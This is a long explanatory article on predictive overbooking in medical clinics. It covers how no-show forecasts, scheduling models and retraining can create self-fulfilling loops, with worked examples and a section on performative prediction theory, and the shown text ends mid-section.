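# Predictive overbooking in clinics and self-fulfilling no-show forecasts

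## No-shows, overbooking and the feedback loop in question

A no-show is a booked appointment that the patient misses without cancelling in time for the clinic to refill the slot. Clinics lose staff time to no-shows, and many respond by overbooking, which means booking more patients into a session than it has room for because some are expected not to come. Double-booking is overbooking in which two patients get the same slot. A clinic can assign shared slots without considering who is likely to miss, or it can use a no-show predictor, a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a patient will miss each appointment. In predictive overbooking, the clinic uses these estimates to decide who shares a slot or where the extra patients go.

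Clinics often put the patients with the highest no-show forecasts in shared slots, and many of these patients do attend. They may then wait longer or get less of the clinician's time. If that makes them less likely to attend their next appointment, the forecast has helped to cause the no-shows it predicted. Several researchers have described this loop, but it is much less certain how often it occurs in clinics.

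### How many appointments patients miss, and why

Jad, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026), in *Global Predictors of Appointment Non-Adherence in Primary Care Settings*, reviewed 27 observational studies from eight countries. Patients missed between 5.2% and 38.0% of appointments, with a median of 14.2%. England's rate is near the low end of that range. Patients there missed 8.2 million hospital outpatient appointments in the year to March 2026, or 5.4% of the total, according to NHS England's *Hospital Outpatient Activity 2025-26* (2026). EMJ's *One in Four Miss NHS Appointments* puts the 2025 figure for general practice at one appointment in 23. The rate was much higher at a San Francisco safety-net hospital (one that treats people whether or not they can pay), where 32.1% of patients missed their endoscopy, according to Blalock, Corona and colleagues (2026) in *Estimated no-show rate from the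 electronic record strongly correlates with endoscopy no-show*.

Part of this spread comes from differences in how studies define a no-show. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, studied MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich and counted a cancellation with less than two days' notice as a no-show. Lenzi, Ben and Stein (2019), in *Development and validation of a patient no-show predictive model*, counted patients of a primary care service in southern Brazil who had not appeared by closing time at 6 pm. The same patient behavior would probably produce a higher no-show rate under the Zurich definition.

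*Which patients miss appointments with general practice and the reasons why* (Parsons, Bryce and Atherton, 2021) is still the best summary of the reasons patients give. It found twelve studies that reported reasons. Seven listed work, family or childcare, five listed forgetting, five listed transport and three listed feeling too ill to come. Some reasons lay with the clinic, with five studies reporting trouble between doctor and patient and three reporting miscommunication, such as a wrong date on an appointment card. Three of the twelve studies recorded the opinions of staff, who may not know why a patient stayed away. The tally does not include a long wait at an earlier visit. This omission is only weak evidence against the loop, since a patient who decides that a visit is not worth a morning's pay may well give "work" as the reason.

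### Why clinics overbook

Lenzi and colleagues note that each missed appointment leaves two people without care, the patient who did not come and the patient who could not get that slot. Where demand is high, the second patient's lost care matters at least as much as the clinician's idle time. At the San Francisco hospital, high demand for endoscopy already meant long waits. In *Preventing Patient Absenteeism*, Reid, Cohen and colleagues (2015) developed a predictor for a US Veterans Affairs clinic expressly as an alternative to putting patients on a waiting list.

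Overbooking causes problems when more patients come than the clinic has slots for. Suppose a session has ten slots and each patient has a 20% chance of not coming. If the clinic books twelve patients, it should expect 9.6 to come on average, which is close to capacity. But if patients decide independently, eleven or twelve will come in about 27% of sessions, and somebody will then wait or the staff will work late. Individual forecasts could reduce these problems, because the clinic can add its extra patients where a no-show is most likely.

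### How a no-show predictor works

A no-show model learns from a clinic's past appointments, whose outcomes are already known. The Zurich group converted 300,862 status updates from the radiology booking system into 38,141 appointments, each labelled as kept or missed. The model's inputs were facts the hospital knew before each appointment. They included the hour and month of the appointment, the patient's age, occupation and distance from the hospital, the lead time (the days between booking and appointment), and the share of earlier appointments the patient had missed. An algorithm searched four-fifths of the appointments for combinations of inputs associated with no-shows, and the group tested the resulting model on the remaining fifth. For a new booking, the model uses the same inputs to estimate the probability of a no-show.

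Other predictors differ mainly in the data available in the records. Epic, which sells health-record software, supplies a ready-made predictor. According to Blalock and colleagues, the inputs to the predictor's second version include insurance type, marital status, substance use, lead time, past emergency visits and past no-shows.

No-show models are usually evaluated by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen missed appointment a higher forecast than a randomly chosen kept one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. HealthDay's *Model Developed for Predicting Missed Appointments in Primary Care* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.852 for a Penn State model built on 1.1 million appointments at family medicine clinics. Medical Economics' *Can AI predict no-shows before they happen?* (2025) describes the same number as "85.2% accuracy",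 but accuracy is the share of forecasts that are correct. Patients missed only 6.9% of those appointments, so a forecast that every patient will come would be about 93% accurate without identifying any no-shows.

Alananzeh, Khabaz and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, reached an AUC of 0.81 for joint-replacement clinics at one academic centre, and 0.77 when they trained on the years to 2023 and tested on 2024 and 2025. The Zurich model scored 0.65 on held-out data and 0.61 in thirteen months of live forecasts. Epic's first version scored lowest of all. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested it at twelve community clinics in Texas and found an AUC of 0.58, not far from guessing, although more than 142 health care organisations use the company's model.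 The high scores come from models tested on data from the same clinics they were trained on, so a clinic that buys a predictor cannot count on matching them.

Even a fairly good predictor is wrong about most of the patients it flags. When Alananzeh and colleagues flagged the fifth of appointments with the highest forecast risk, they caught about 60% of the no-shows, but only about 20% of the flagged patients failed to come. In a clinic that double-books by forecast, the flagged patients who do attend face the consequences of the shared slot.

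A model can rank patients well by risk and still give the wrong probabilities. It is well calibrated if its forecast probabilities match observed frequencies, so that patients miss about 20% of the appointments given a 20% forecast. In San Francisco, Epic's forecasts rose and fell closely with the actual rates but were far too low. Patients missed about 29% of the appointments with a 10% forecast and about 42% of those with a 20% forecast. At the Texas clinics, the average forecast was almost exactly right, but the model overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones. A clinic that double-booked based on such forecasts would have more of its predicted no-shows arrive than it had planned for.

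### How one missed visit raises the next forecast

Attendance history is usually among the strongest inputs to a no-show model. Alananzeh and colleagues found it the strongest, with each additional ten percentage points in the share of past visits missed at other clinics associated with about 26% higher odds of a no-show. In Zurich the patient's past no-show rate was a strong predictor, and in Brazil previous attendance ranked second, behind the type of appointment. In the Penn State model lead time mattered most, with earlier no-shows further down the list. *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, a study of dental appointments, had no patient identifiers in its data, so its model could not use attendance history, and its AUC was only 0.69.

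The figure from Alananzeh and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how much one missed visit raises a patient's forecast. Suppose a patient has kept all four of her earlier appointments, has a forecast of 6.9% (the average in their data), and then misses a fifth. Her share of missed visits goes from zero to 20%, and with everything else equal her next forecast rises to about 10.5%. For a patient with 49 kept visits, a first no-show would raise the same forecast only to about 7.2%. A missed visit therefore counts more against patients with short records. The forecast rises whatever the reason for the missed visit, because the model takes past no-shows as an input.

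### The four links

In the feedback loop, the forecast decides the patient's slot, the slot makes the visit worse, the worse visit makes the patient less likely to attend later, and a missed visit raises the next no-show forecast. Ruth, an invented patient used here to illustrate the loop, works shifts and lives an hour by bus from the clinic.

Ruth's first visit is in March. She has no history at the clinic, but she booked seven weeks ahead and lives far away, so the model estimates a 25% chance that she won't come, and the scheduling software books her and another patient for 10:00. Both come. Ruth sees the doctor at 10:50 and gets ten minutes instead of twenty. Her second visit, a follow-up in June, falls on a workday. She remembers March, decides the appointment isn't worth the lost pay, and doesn't go. The clinic's records now show one visit kept and one missed. When she books a third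 visit for September, the model estimates a 40% chance that she'll miss it, and the software double-books her again.

Ruth might have missed the June visit anyway, so the claim is about chances. Suppose that of a hundred patients like her, 20 would miss the June visit if the doctor had seen them on time in March, and 30 would miss it after the long wait. The shared slot is then responsible for ten of the 30 missed visits, though the records don't show which ten. Each visit Ruth keeps weakens the loop, because it lowers the share she has missed and usually her next no-show forecast.

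The March forecast for these hundred patients was self-fulfilling, meaning that it made the predicted outcome more likely because people acted on it. Acting on a self-negating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. If the clinic had used the same 25% as a reason to ring Ruth and offer her a time outside her shift, it might have lowered her chance of missing the visit. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, faced this choice with Epic's tool. They worried about what overbooking would do to disadvantaged patients, so they used a revised model only for measures meant to help the patient.

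Good calibration does not rule out the loop. If the model gives each of the hundred patients a 30% chance of missing the June visit and 30 of them miss it, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, even though the clinic caused a third of the no-shows.

Double-booking Ruth's slot cannot make her miss the March visit, because she does not know that the clinic has given someone else the same time. She finds out, if at all, in the waiting room. If she loses patience and goes home, the clinic will probably record that she left without being seen, which both Alananzeh and colleagues and Agovi and colleagues counted separately from no-shows. Any effect of double-booking on no-shows must therefore come through later visits, so a study that looks only at attendance in the overbooked session will miss it.

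Researchers have mostly described the loop as a risk. Samorani, in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, writes that a bad experience in the waiting room may lower a patient's engagement and so increase no-shows further. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, call it a feedback loop in which care becomes harder to reach and less worth seeking. The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* (2023) describes a "vicious cycle" for low-income patients whom Epic's tool apparently led clinics to double-book. These are arguments about what is likely to happen, and they include no count of how many patients came back.

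### The barriers a forecast can create

The barrier these writers mostly have in mind is a longer in-clinic wait, the time in minutes from the appointment (or the patient's arrival, if later) until the clinician sees the patient. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, explain that efficient schedules put likely no-shows into overbooked slots or right after them, where waits tend to be longest. If one racial group has higher predicted no-show rates, its members wait longer. Shanklin and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a patient may not see the clinician at all.

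A clinician who refuses to run late may cut visits short to spare patients the wait, and a hurried visit could affect later attendance just as much as a wait would. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) reports that patients at a Texas network of publicly supported clinics were less likely to miss later appointments after longer visits. The title implies causation, but the study is observational and doesn't establish it.

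A clinic can also act on a high forecast without double-booking, by refusing a date or offering a later one. Long lead times are associated with more no-shows (in the Penn State data, especially those over 60 days), so putting a patient off for two months may make them more likely to miss the appointment. The forecast could then fulfil itself within a single booking. Alananzeh and colleagues warn against using predictions to restrict access to appointments in this way, and recommend reminders, transport and flexible times instead.

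Dismissal, in which the practice stops treating the patient, is the most severe barrier. A practice is more likely to dismiss a patient based on a count of missed visits than on a forecast, but a predictor that relies heavily on that count will flag much the same people. Dismissal also lowers the practice's no-show rate and leaves no later appointment that could show whether the patient would have come.

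## Scheduling models: from a forecast to a slot

Scheduling software turns a no-show forecast into a slot by comparing what different schedules would cost. The usual measure is the schedule cost, a weighted sum of the patients' in-clinic waits, the clinician's idle time and the clinician's overtime:

schedule cost = w × waiting minutes + i × idle minutes + o × overtime minutes

Nobody knows beforehand who will come, so the software uses expected minutes, averaged over every combination of patients who might attend. The clinic chooses the weights w, i and o. *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026) weights an idle minute at one, five or ten times a minute of a patient's waiting, and an overtime minute at one and a half times an idle minute. At the highest weight, saving the clinician one idle minute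 justifies making patients wait up to ten minutes in total.

The formula in that paper multiplies each patient's waiting cost by the probability that she attends, because a patient who doesn't come doesn't wait. With w set to 1, a 30-minute delay adds 27 units to the total for a patient with a 90% chance of attending and 18 for one with a 60% chance. Minimising the total therefore steers delays towards patients with high no-show forecasts.

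Zacharias and Pinedo (2014), in *Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows and Overbooking*, studied this cost for patients who differ in their no-show probabilities and in the weight given to their waiting time. They first assumed that the scheduler has the full list of patients for the session, and derived a rule that orders patients by a single number calculated from their characteristics. Because most clinics take bookings one at a time, Zacharias and Pinedo also proposed a shortcut that gives each new caller one of the remaining slots. Minimising this cost produces the pattern that Samorani and colleagues described, in which the patients most likely to miss their appointments are placed in or straight after a double-booked slot.

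### A session with five patients

Suppose a session runs from 9:00 to 11:00, with four 30-minute slots and five patients. Patients a and b each have a 90% chance of attending, and c, d and e each have a 60% chance. The clinic books a at 9:00, d and e together at 9:30, c at 10:00 and b at 10:30. Every visit takes 30 minutes, everyone who attends is on time, and if d and e both come, the clinic tosses a coin to decide who goes first.

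Patient a never waits. If d attends, there is a 60% chance that e does too, and then a 50% chance that d goes second and waits 30 minutes, so her expected wait is 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 minutes. The same goes for e. Patient c waits 30 minutes if d and e both came, which happens in 36% of sessions, so her expected wait is 10.8 minutes. Patient b waits 30 minutes only if c, d and e all came, so her expected wait is 0.216 × 30, or about 6.5 minutes. Given that they attend, the three likelier no-shows (c, d and e) wait 9.6 minutes on average, and a and b wait 3.2. Each actual wait is either zero or 30 minutes, and d has a 30% chance of the longer one.

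The clinic could instead book c first, then a and b together, then d, then e. The table gives the expected minutes per session for these two orders and two others.

| Order of patients | Total waiting | Idle time | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| a; d and e; c; b | 23.1 | 17.8 | 5.8 |
| c; a and b; d; e | 47.6 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| a; b; d and e; c | 17.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| d and e; c; a; b | 28.4 | 17.2 | 5.2 |

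Pairing a with b doubles the waiting and adds idle time and overtime, so this order is worse whatever the weights. Patients a and b both attend in 81% of sessions, against 36% for d and e. A delay also lasts longer when reliable patients follow the shared slot, because the clinician can catch up only when somebody fails to come. In the first order, c gets the slot after the pair because swapping c with b would raise total waiting from 23.1 to 26.4 minutes and leave idle time and overtime unchanged.

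The weights on idle time and waiting time affect which slot to double, but not who shares it. If an idle minute and a waiting minute have equal weight, the best schedule with one shared slot is a, then b, then d and e together, then c. If an idle minute has five times the weight of a waiting minute, the best schedule puts d and e together at the start of the session, followed by c.

The forecasts in this example are exactly right, so prediction error does not cause the gap between 9.6 and 3.2 minutes. Having a and b share a slot would raise the likelier no-shows' average wait to 13 minutes, because d and e would then queue behind two people who nearly always come. The likelier no-shows would wait less if they had slots to themselves, or if the scheduler used a different objective, such as the race-aware one that Samorani and colleagues tested, which minimises the waits of the racial group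 expected to wait longest.

### From a flat rule to individual forecasts

The schedule cost is useful for comparing ways of fitting in the same patients, but it leaves out the benefit of seeing an extra one. If the clinic in the example turned c away and gave the others a slot each, nobody would wait, there would be no overtime, and the clinician would be idle for 30 minutes on average. At five to one, the schedule cost is 150 units, slightly less than the 156 for the first schedule in the table. A clinic that counted only these costs might not overbook.

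LaGanga and Lawrence (2005), in *Clinical Appointment Scheduling*, added the missing benefit as a value M for each patient seen. This value may be a fee or, in a non-profit clinic, the good the visit does. A clinic with room for N patients and a no-show rate R then loses M × N × R a day. With 20 patients, $100 each and a 30% no-show rate, the loss is $600. To recover it, the clinic books K = N/S patients, where S is the share who attend, so that expected attendance equals capacity. It spreads these bookings evenly over the session, which shortens the gap between appointments to S times the length of a visit.

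In one set of worked cases, a clinic has room for five patients and half of all patients attend, so it books ten at half-length intervals. Exactly five come in about 25% of sessions, and the result still depends on which five. If every second patient comes, starting with the first, nobody waits and the clinician finishes on time. If the first, second, third, fifth and seventh patients come, the clinician still finishes on time, but with 30-minute visits the patients wait a combined 105 minutes. Overbooking can therefore cause waits even when the right number of patients attend, and a clinic that tracks only attendance will miss them.

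The rule uses one attendance rate for everybody. Huang and Hanauer (2014), in *Patient no-show predictive model development using multiple data sources*, replaced that rate with a forecast for each patient. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to ten years of records from one general pediatrics clinic, covering 104,799 visits by 7,988 children. They then used a cut-off of 0.74 to convert each probability into a prediction of "show" or "no-show". The clinic would overbook the appointments of predicted no-shows. The predictions were wrong for 13.9% of the visits held back for testing.

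Compared with common flat overbooking methods, which ignore who the patients are, this approach cut waiting by at least 6%, overtime by 27% and total cost by 3%. The figures in the abstract are totals, so patients with high no-show forecasts could have waited longer even though patients as a group waited less. The comparison was between two ways of overbooking, so it doesn't show whether patients would be better off without overbooking.

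### Two schedulers from 2026

Recent work has moved from fixed cut-offs to software that decides case by case. In *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Amalina and An (2026) trained a scheduler that can give each patient requesting an appointment a slot alone, give them a shared slot, or reject the request. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The scheduler trained on a simulated clinic that received about 100 requests a day over 14 days. They based the simulation on 101,532 appointments from 2018 at a large health care provider in the Middle East.

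The reward combined three objectives. Effective slot utilisation is 1 if exactly one patient attends a slot and 0 if none or two do. Double-show avoidance is 1 if only one of the patients in a double-booked slot comes and 0 if both do. Attendance balance is highest when the expected number of attending patients is exactly one. Two patients who each have a 50% forecast chance of attending would get a perfect balance score, although both would come a quarter of the time.

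Amalina and An trained ten versions with different weights on these objectives. In nine of them, exactly one patient attended in 76% to 79% of slots, compared with 68% to 71% under simple rules that double-booked anyone whose no-show forecast was above a set level, and 64% under single-booking. The tenth version, rewarded only for avoiding double shows, did no better than single-booking. The learned schedulers were no better than the simple rules at avoiding collisions, with both patients coming in for roughly 6% to 9% of the shared slots. None of the schedulers turned anybody away in the tests. An analysis of the trained software found that a high no-show forecast was the strongest influence towards double-booking, so the first link of the loop arose in training without being written in as a rule.

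Amalina and An leave in-clinic waits out of their model, which stops when the patient arrives or fails to arrive. A slot where two patients come scores 0 for utilisation, the same as an empty slot, and the model does not count the delay the second patient causes in the next slot. In the five-patient session, the reward would not include patient c's expected wait of 10.8 minutes. They list waiting times as an extension for future work.

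Attendance in Amalina and An's simulation is also drawn at random using the forecast probability, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated by construction. When they shifted the forecasts by 3%, the total reward changed by less than 1% in most cases. A 5% shift did more harm, and overestimating no-show risk was worse than underestimating it because it led to too much double-booking. Real errors can be much larger. Epic's overestimates at the Texas clinics were for high-risk patients, whom such a scheduler would double-book first.

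Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi's September 2026 model includes patients' waits in the cost of a schedule. It covers one clinician and one session, takes the order of the patients as given, and finds the appointment times with the lowest expected cost. Each patient has her own distribution of visit lengths, and her chances of missing the appointment, or of arriving early or late, depend on who she is and the time of day. Earlier models usually simplified some of this, for instance by giving all patients the same no-show probability, because the number of possible combinations of outcomes grows so fast. This model avoids listing the combinations by tracking only the probability that each visit ends at each possible time and calculating the next visit's probabilities from those.

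Using individual, time-specific no-show probabilities cut total cost by 67% on average. Using individual visit lengths cut it by 34%, and using individual punctuality cut it by 12%. Even the best version of a classical rule that books two patients at the start and the rest at fixed intervals had a total cost 97% higher than the optimal schedule. However, these results come from generated patients. The personal part of each no-show probability was a random number between minus 30 and plus 30 percentage points, and the model was given the true probabilities. A clinic whose predictor has an AUC of 0.6 knows much less about its patients. Computing a schedule also took about five hours per session on average, and the largest sessions had 14 patients.

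The paper tests the effects of higher and lower attendance, and mentions incentives and bad experiences at the clinic as possible causes. But the researchers set the change in attendance themselves, using a scaling factor. Long waits do not make the simulated patients less likely to come back, so even this detailed model cannot produce the loop.

### When waits lower attendance

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other, makes it possible to drop the assumption that attendance is fixed. The players are the clinic, which decides how much to overbook, and its patient population, which decides whether to keep appointments. The clinic's payoff is its net profit. A patient's payoff can be written as the value of the visit minus the travel, the lost pay and the expected wait. Overbooking lengthens the wait, which lowers the payoff from attending, so more patients stay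 away. Whether overbooking raises the clinic's profit then depends mainly on how strongly patients react to waiting.

In the earlier example of a ten-slot session with 20% no-shows, the clinic sees eight patients on average if it does not overbook. If it books twelve, it sees more than eight on average as long as attendance stays above 8/12, or about 67%. The real break-even attendance rate is higher, because the clinic also has to pay for overtime on days when too many patients come.

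A clinic may also respond to the new no-shows by overbooking more. Suppose it applies LaGanga and Lawrence's rule repeatedly, using the latest attendance rate each time, and every booking beyond ten lowers attendance by 1.5 percentage points. At 80% attendance, the rule gives an average of 12.5 bookings per session. Attendance then falls to about 76%, the rule gives 13.1 bookings, and the process eventually settles at 75% attendance and 13.3 bookings. If every extra booking lowers attendance by three points, it settles at 60% attendance and 16.7 bookings. At four points it never settles, because bookings keep rising as attendance falls.

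In the three-point case the no-show rate has doubled, yet the clinic still sees an average of ten patients per session. A manager who tracked only that average would notice nothing wrong. But attendance varies more from day to day, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 patients, up from 1.4 at the start, so some days have more empty slots and others have more overtime.

Overbooking could also increase attendance. If the clinic double-books selectively and keeps updating its choices, patients can have an incentive to keep their appointments, because doing so earns them a slot of their own. This works only if patients know about the policy and can change their standing. Ruth doesn't know about it, and good attendance would not change the distance and lead time used in her first forecast. A published rule based only on past attendance would create a stronger incentive, but the clinic would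 lose some of the accuracy it bought the predictor for.

In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Arkansas, *Exploring the Association Between Patient Waiting Time, No-Shows and Overbooking Strategy*, Nguyen (2017) simulated how waiting affects later attendance. The model represents one doctor who has about 13 patients a day over a month. Patients start with a no-show probability of 5%, 17.5% or 36.25%. If a patient's wait exceeds a set tolerance, her no-show probability for the next visit rises by a set amount. Nguyen ran 120 scenarios, with tolerances from 10 to 50 minutes, increases of 1, 5, 10 or 15 percentage points, and up to five extra patients a day.

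With a tolerance of 10 minutes and an increase of 10 points, the clinic had 41 no-shows a month when it did not overbook, 69 when it added two patients a day and 103 when it added five. Adding five patients raised bookings by about 38%, but no-shows rose to two and a half times the original number, far more than the extra bookings alone would explain. With five extra patients and the same tolerance, the average wait fell from 56 minutes to 37 as the increase went from 1 point to 15, because so many more patients stayed away. A clinic that judged its overbooking by the average wait would have thought that things were improving.

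These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Nguyen found no observational study that measured how much a wait raises the chance of a no-show, so the increases are assumed. In the simulation, a patient's no-show probability can go up but never down, however many short waits she has, which exaggerates the growth over a month. The clinic also adds the same number of extra patients every day, whatever the forecasts. The thesis therefore simulates a loop between overbooking and no-shows for the whole clinic, but leaves out the step in which the clinic uses a forecast to choose which patient gets the bad slot.

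### When overbooking shortens the queue for appointments

Patients also wait for the appointment itself, and overbooking can shorten that wait. Green and Savin (2008), in *Reducing Delays for Medical Appointments*, modelled a doctor's appointment book as a queue in which the chance of a no-show grows with the backlog. Their formula is

no-show rate = m − (m − s) × e^(−k/C)

where k is the backlog when the patient books, s is the no-show rate for same-day appointments, m is the highest rate, and C sets how quickly the rate climbs from s to m. For an MRI facility at Columbia University's medical centre, the best fit was s = 1%, m = 31% and C = 50 days. For a mental health clinic in Baltimore it was s = 15%, m = 51% and C = 9 days. Green and Savin had only eight data points for the first curve and four for the second, and warned that with three parameters a close fit was no surprise.

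In the model, a no-show wastes a slot, and some of the patients who missed then rebook at the end of the queue. This lengthens the backlog, which causes more no-shows, so more demand can mean that the doctor sees fewer patients. On the MRI curve, a doctor with 20 slots a day would see about 19.8 patients if everyone came within the day, but only 15.6 with a 60-day backlog. Green and Savin used the model to work out how many patients a practice can take on and still offer same-day appointments. They did not study overbooking.

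Their model nevertheless gives a reason to expect overbooking to improve attendance. A clinic that fills slots that would otherwise be empty works through its backlog faster, so later patients get earlier appointments and are more likely to come. If overbooking cut the backlog from 30 days to 10, the no-show rate would fall from about 14.5% to 6.4% on the MRI curve. On the Baltimore curve, cutting the backlog from 60 days to 40 would lower the rate by less than half a percentage point, because the rate is already close to its maximum after a month.

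The five-patient session gives a rough estimate of the harm from longer in-clinic waits. Patients c, d and e each have about a one-in-three chance of a 30-minute wait if they attend. If such a wait makes the next no-show ten percentage points more likely, as in Ruth's case, their no-show rate rises by about three points on average. The eight-point gain on the MRI curve outweighs that rise, but the half-point gain on the Baltimore curve does not. Theory alone cannot settle whether predictive overbooking raises or lowers attendance. That depends on how long the backlog is, how strongly patients react to each kind of wait, and whether the curves reflect an effect of delay or only a difference between patients who book early and late, which has to be checked in patient records.

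The gain from a shorter backlog may also not last. LaGanga and Lawrence assume there are always enough patients to fill every appointment. If the practice uses the freed capacity to register new patients, the backlog returns and the shared slots remain. Liu and Ziya (2014), in *Panel Size and Overbooking Decisions for Appointment-Based Services under Patient No-Shows*, treat the number of patients on a doctor's list and the amount of overbooking as related decisions, and assume that no-shows become more likely as the lead time grows.

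A clinic can shorten lead times without double-booking anyone by limiting how far ahead patients may book. *Optimal choice* (2016) examines such a limit as an alternative to overbooking or a smaller patient list. On the MRI curve, a limit of 15 days would keep the no-show rate at or below about 9%. Patients who found no free date within the window would have to call again or go elsewhere, so the clinic would be shortening lead times by refusing some requests.

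The benefits and burdens of predictive overbooking are also spread differently across patients. Everyone on the list gets an earlier appointment, which slightly lowers their no-show forecast because most predictors use lead time as an input. The extra waiting in the clinic falls mainly on the patients whose forecasts were already highest. A clinic's overall no-show rate could therefore fall while the rate among its double-booked patients rose.

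## Performative prediction: the theory of forecasts that change their outcomes

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes the distribution of the outcomes they predict. It covers the case where a clinic retrains its predictor on attendance records that its own schedule helped to produce. Even the game-theoretic model, in which attendance responds to overbooking, does not follow individual forecasts into this retraining.

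*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of forecasts that change their outcomes to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because people would change their behavior in response to an authoritative forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast could still be correct by treating the outcome as a function of the published forecast. If that function is continuous, and forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. On a graph, an unbroken line from the left edge of a square to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. A forecaster who knew how people would react could publish that forecast and be right, although the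 outcome might be one that nobody wanted.

### The distribution map and performative risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Its first example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as likely to default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely.

Machine learning usually adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to minimize its average loss (a penalty for forecasting errors) on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced D with D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys model θ and acts on its forecasts. The function that links each model to its data distribution is the distribution map. In a clinic, D(θ) describes the attendance records the clinic would collect if it scheduled with model θ. A different model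 would put different patients in shared slots and so produce different records.

The performative risk of a model is then

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

where z is one record, ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on that record, and E is the average over all records. In words, performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

There are two ways for a model to be the best under this definition. A performatively stable model, θPS, is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces:

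θPS = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θPS)

A clinic that retrained such a model on its latest records would get the same model back. A performatively optimal model, θPO, has the lowest performative risk of all:

θPO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The formula for stability compares all candidate models on the same data, so a clinic can check stability from its current records. To check optimality, the clinic would have to know what its records would have looked like under every other model, because that formula evaluates each model on the data that using it would produce.

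### Retraining until the forecast comes true

The simplest model has one kind of patient and one no-show forecast, θ. The loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 for a missed visit and 0 for a kept one, so training sets θ to the no-show rate in the records. The no-show rates in the examples below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose a patient whose forecast is θ misses later visits with probability 0.15 + 0.25θ. She would miss 15% of visits if her forecast were zero and the clinic never double-booked her. The coefficient 0.25 measures how strongly her forecast affects her later no-shows. For instance, it would be 0.25 if each extra percentage point of forecast made a long wait 2.5 points more likely, and a long wait raised the chance of a later no-show by ten points, as it did for patients like Ruth.

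The clinic first trains its predictor on records from before it overbooked, so the forecast is 15%. Once the clinic acts on this forecast, the patient misses 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 18.75% of visits. The clinic retrains, the forecast becomes 18.75%, and she misses 19.7%. With further retraining, the forecast approaches 20%, where it would stop changing because a 20% forecast produces a miss rate of 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 20%. The table shows this case and two others.

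| No-show probability at forecast θ | Starting forecast | After one retraining | After two | After three | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 + 0.25θ | 15.0% | 18.8% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 0.225 + 0.25θ | 22.5% | 28.1% | 29.5% | 29.9% | 30% |
| 0.15 − 0.25θ | 15.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 12% |

The second row shows a group of patients who would miss 22.5% of visits even without double-booking, perhaps because they live further away. Their forecast ends at 30%. Both groups reacted to a forecast in the same way, but the gap between them grew from 7.5 points to 10, so the clinic caused a quarter of the final gap.

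In the third row, a high forecast brings help, such as a phone call or a lift to the clinic, so each percentage point added to the forecast lowers the no-show rate by a quarter of a point. The forecast overshoots slightly and settles at 12%. It is self-negating, while the forecasts in the other two rows are self-fulfilling.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

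ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. In the example ε is 0.25, because a one-point change in the forecast changes the no-show rate by a quarter of a point. The strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit. The smoothness, β, measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. For squared error γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is ε < 1. A clinic's forecasts will therefore settle with retraining if raising a patient's forecast by ten points raises her no-show rate by less than ten points. If ε were 1, a forecast that began at 15% would rise by 15 points at each retraining until it reached 100%.

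A loop that converges can still do a lot of harm. With a coefficient of 0.5, the forecasts for the two groups would settle at 30% and 45%, twice their original levels. But the earlier session with five patients suggests a much weaker loop. In that session, a 30-point difference in forecast went with a difference of about 21 points in the chance of a long wait. If a long wait raises the chance of the next no-show by ten points, later attendance differs by about two points. The sensitivity is then about 0.07, and retraining would widen the 30-point gap only to about 32 points.

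The loop would also take time to appear. The basic theory assumes that people have fully reacted to a model before the next retraining, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes versions in which only part of the population has. If half of the remaining reaction happened in each round, the forecast in the first row would be 18.8% after three retrainings instead of 19.9%, though it would still end at 20%. A clinic that retrained once a year would see its no-show rate rise slowly over several years, and could easily attribute the rise to something else.

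### The most accurate forecast can be a false one

For the first patient, the performative risk of any forecast θ works out as

PR(θ) = 0.15 − 0.05θ + 0.5θ²

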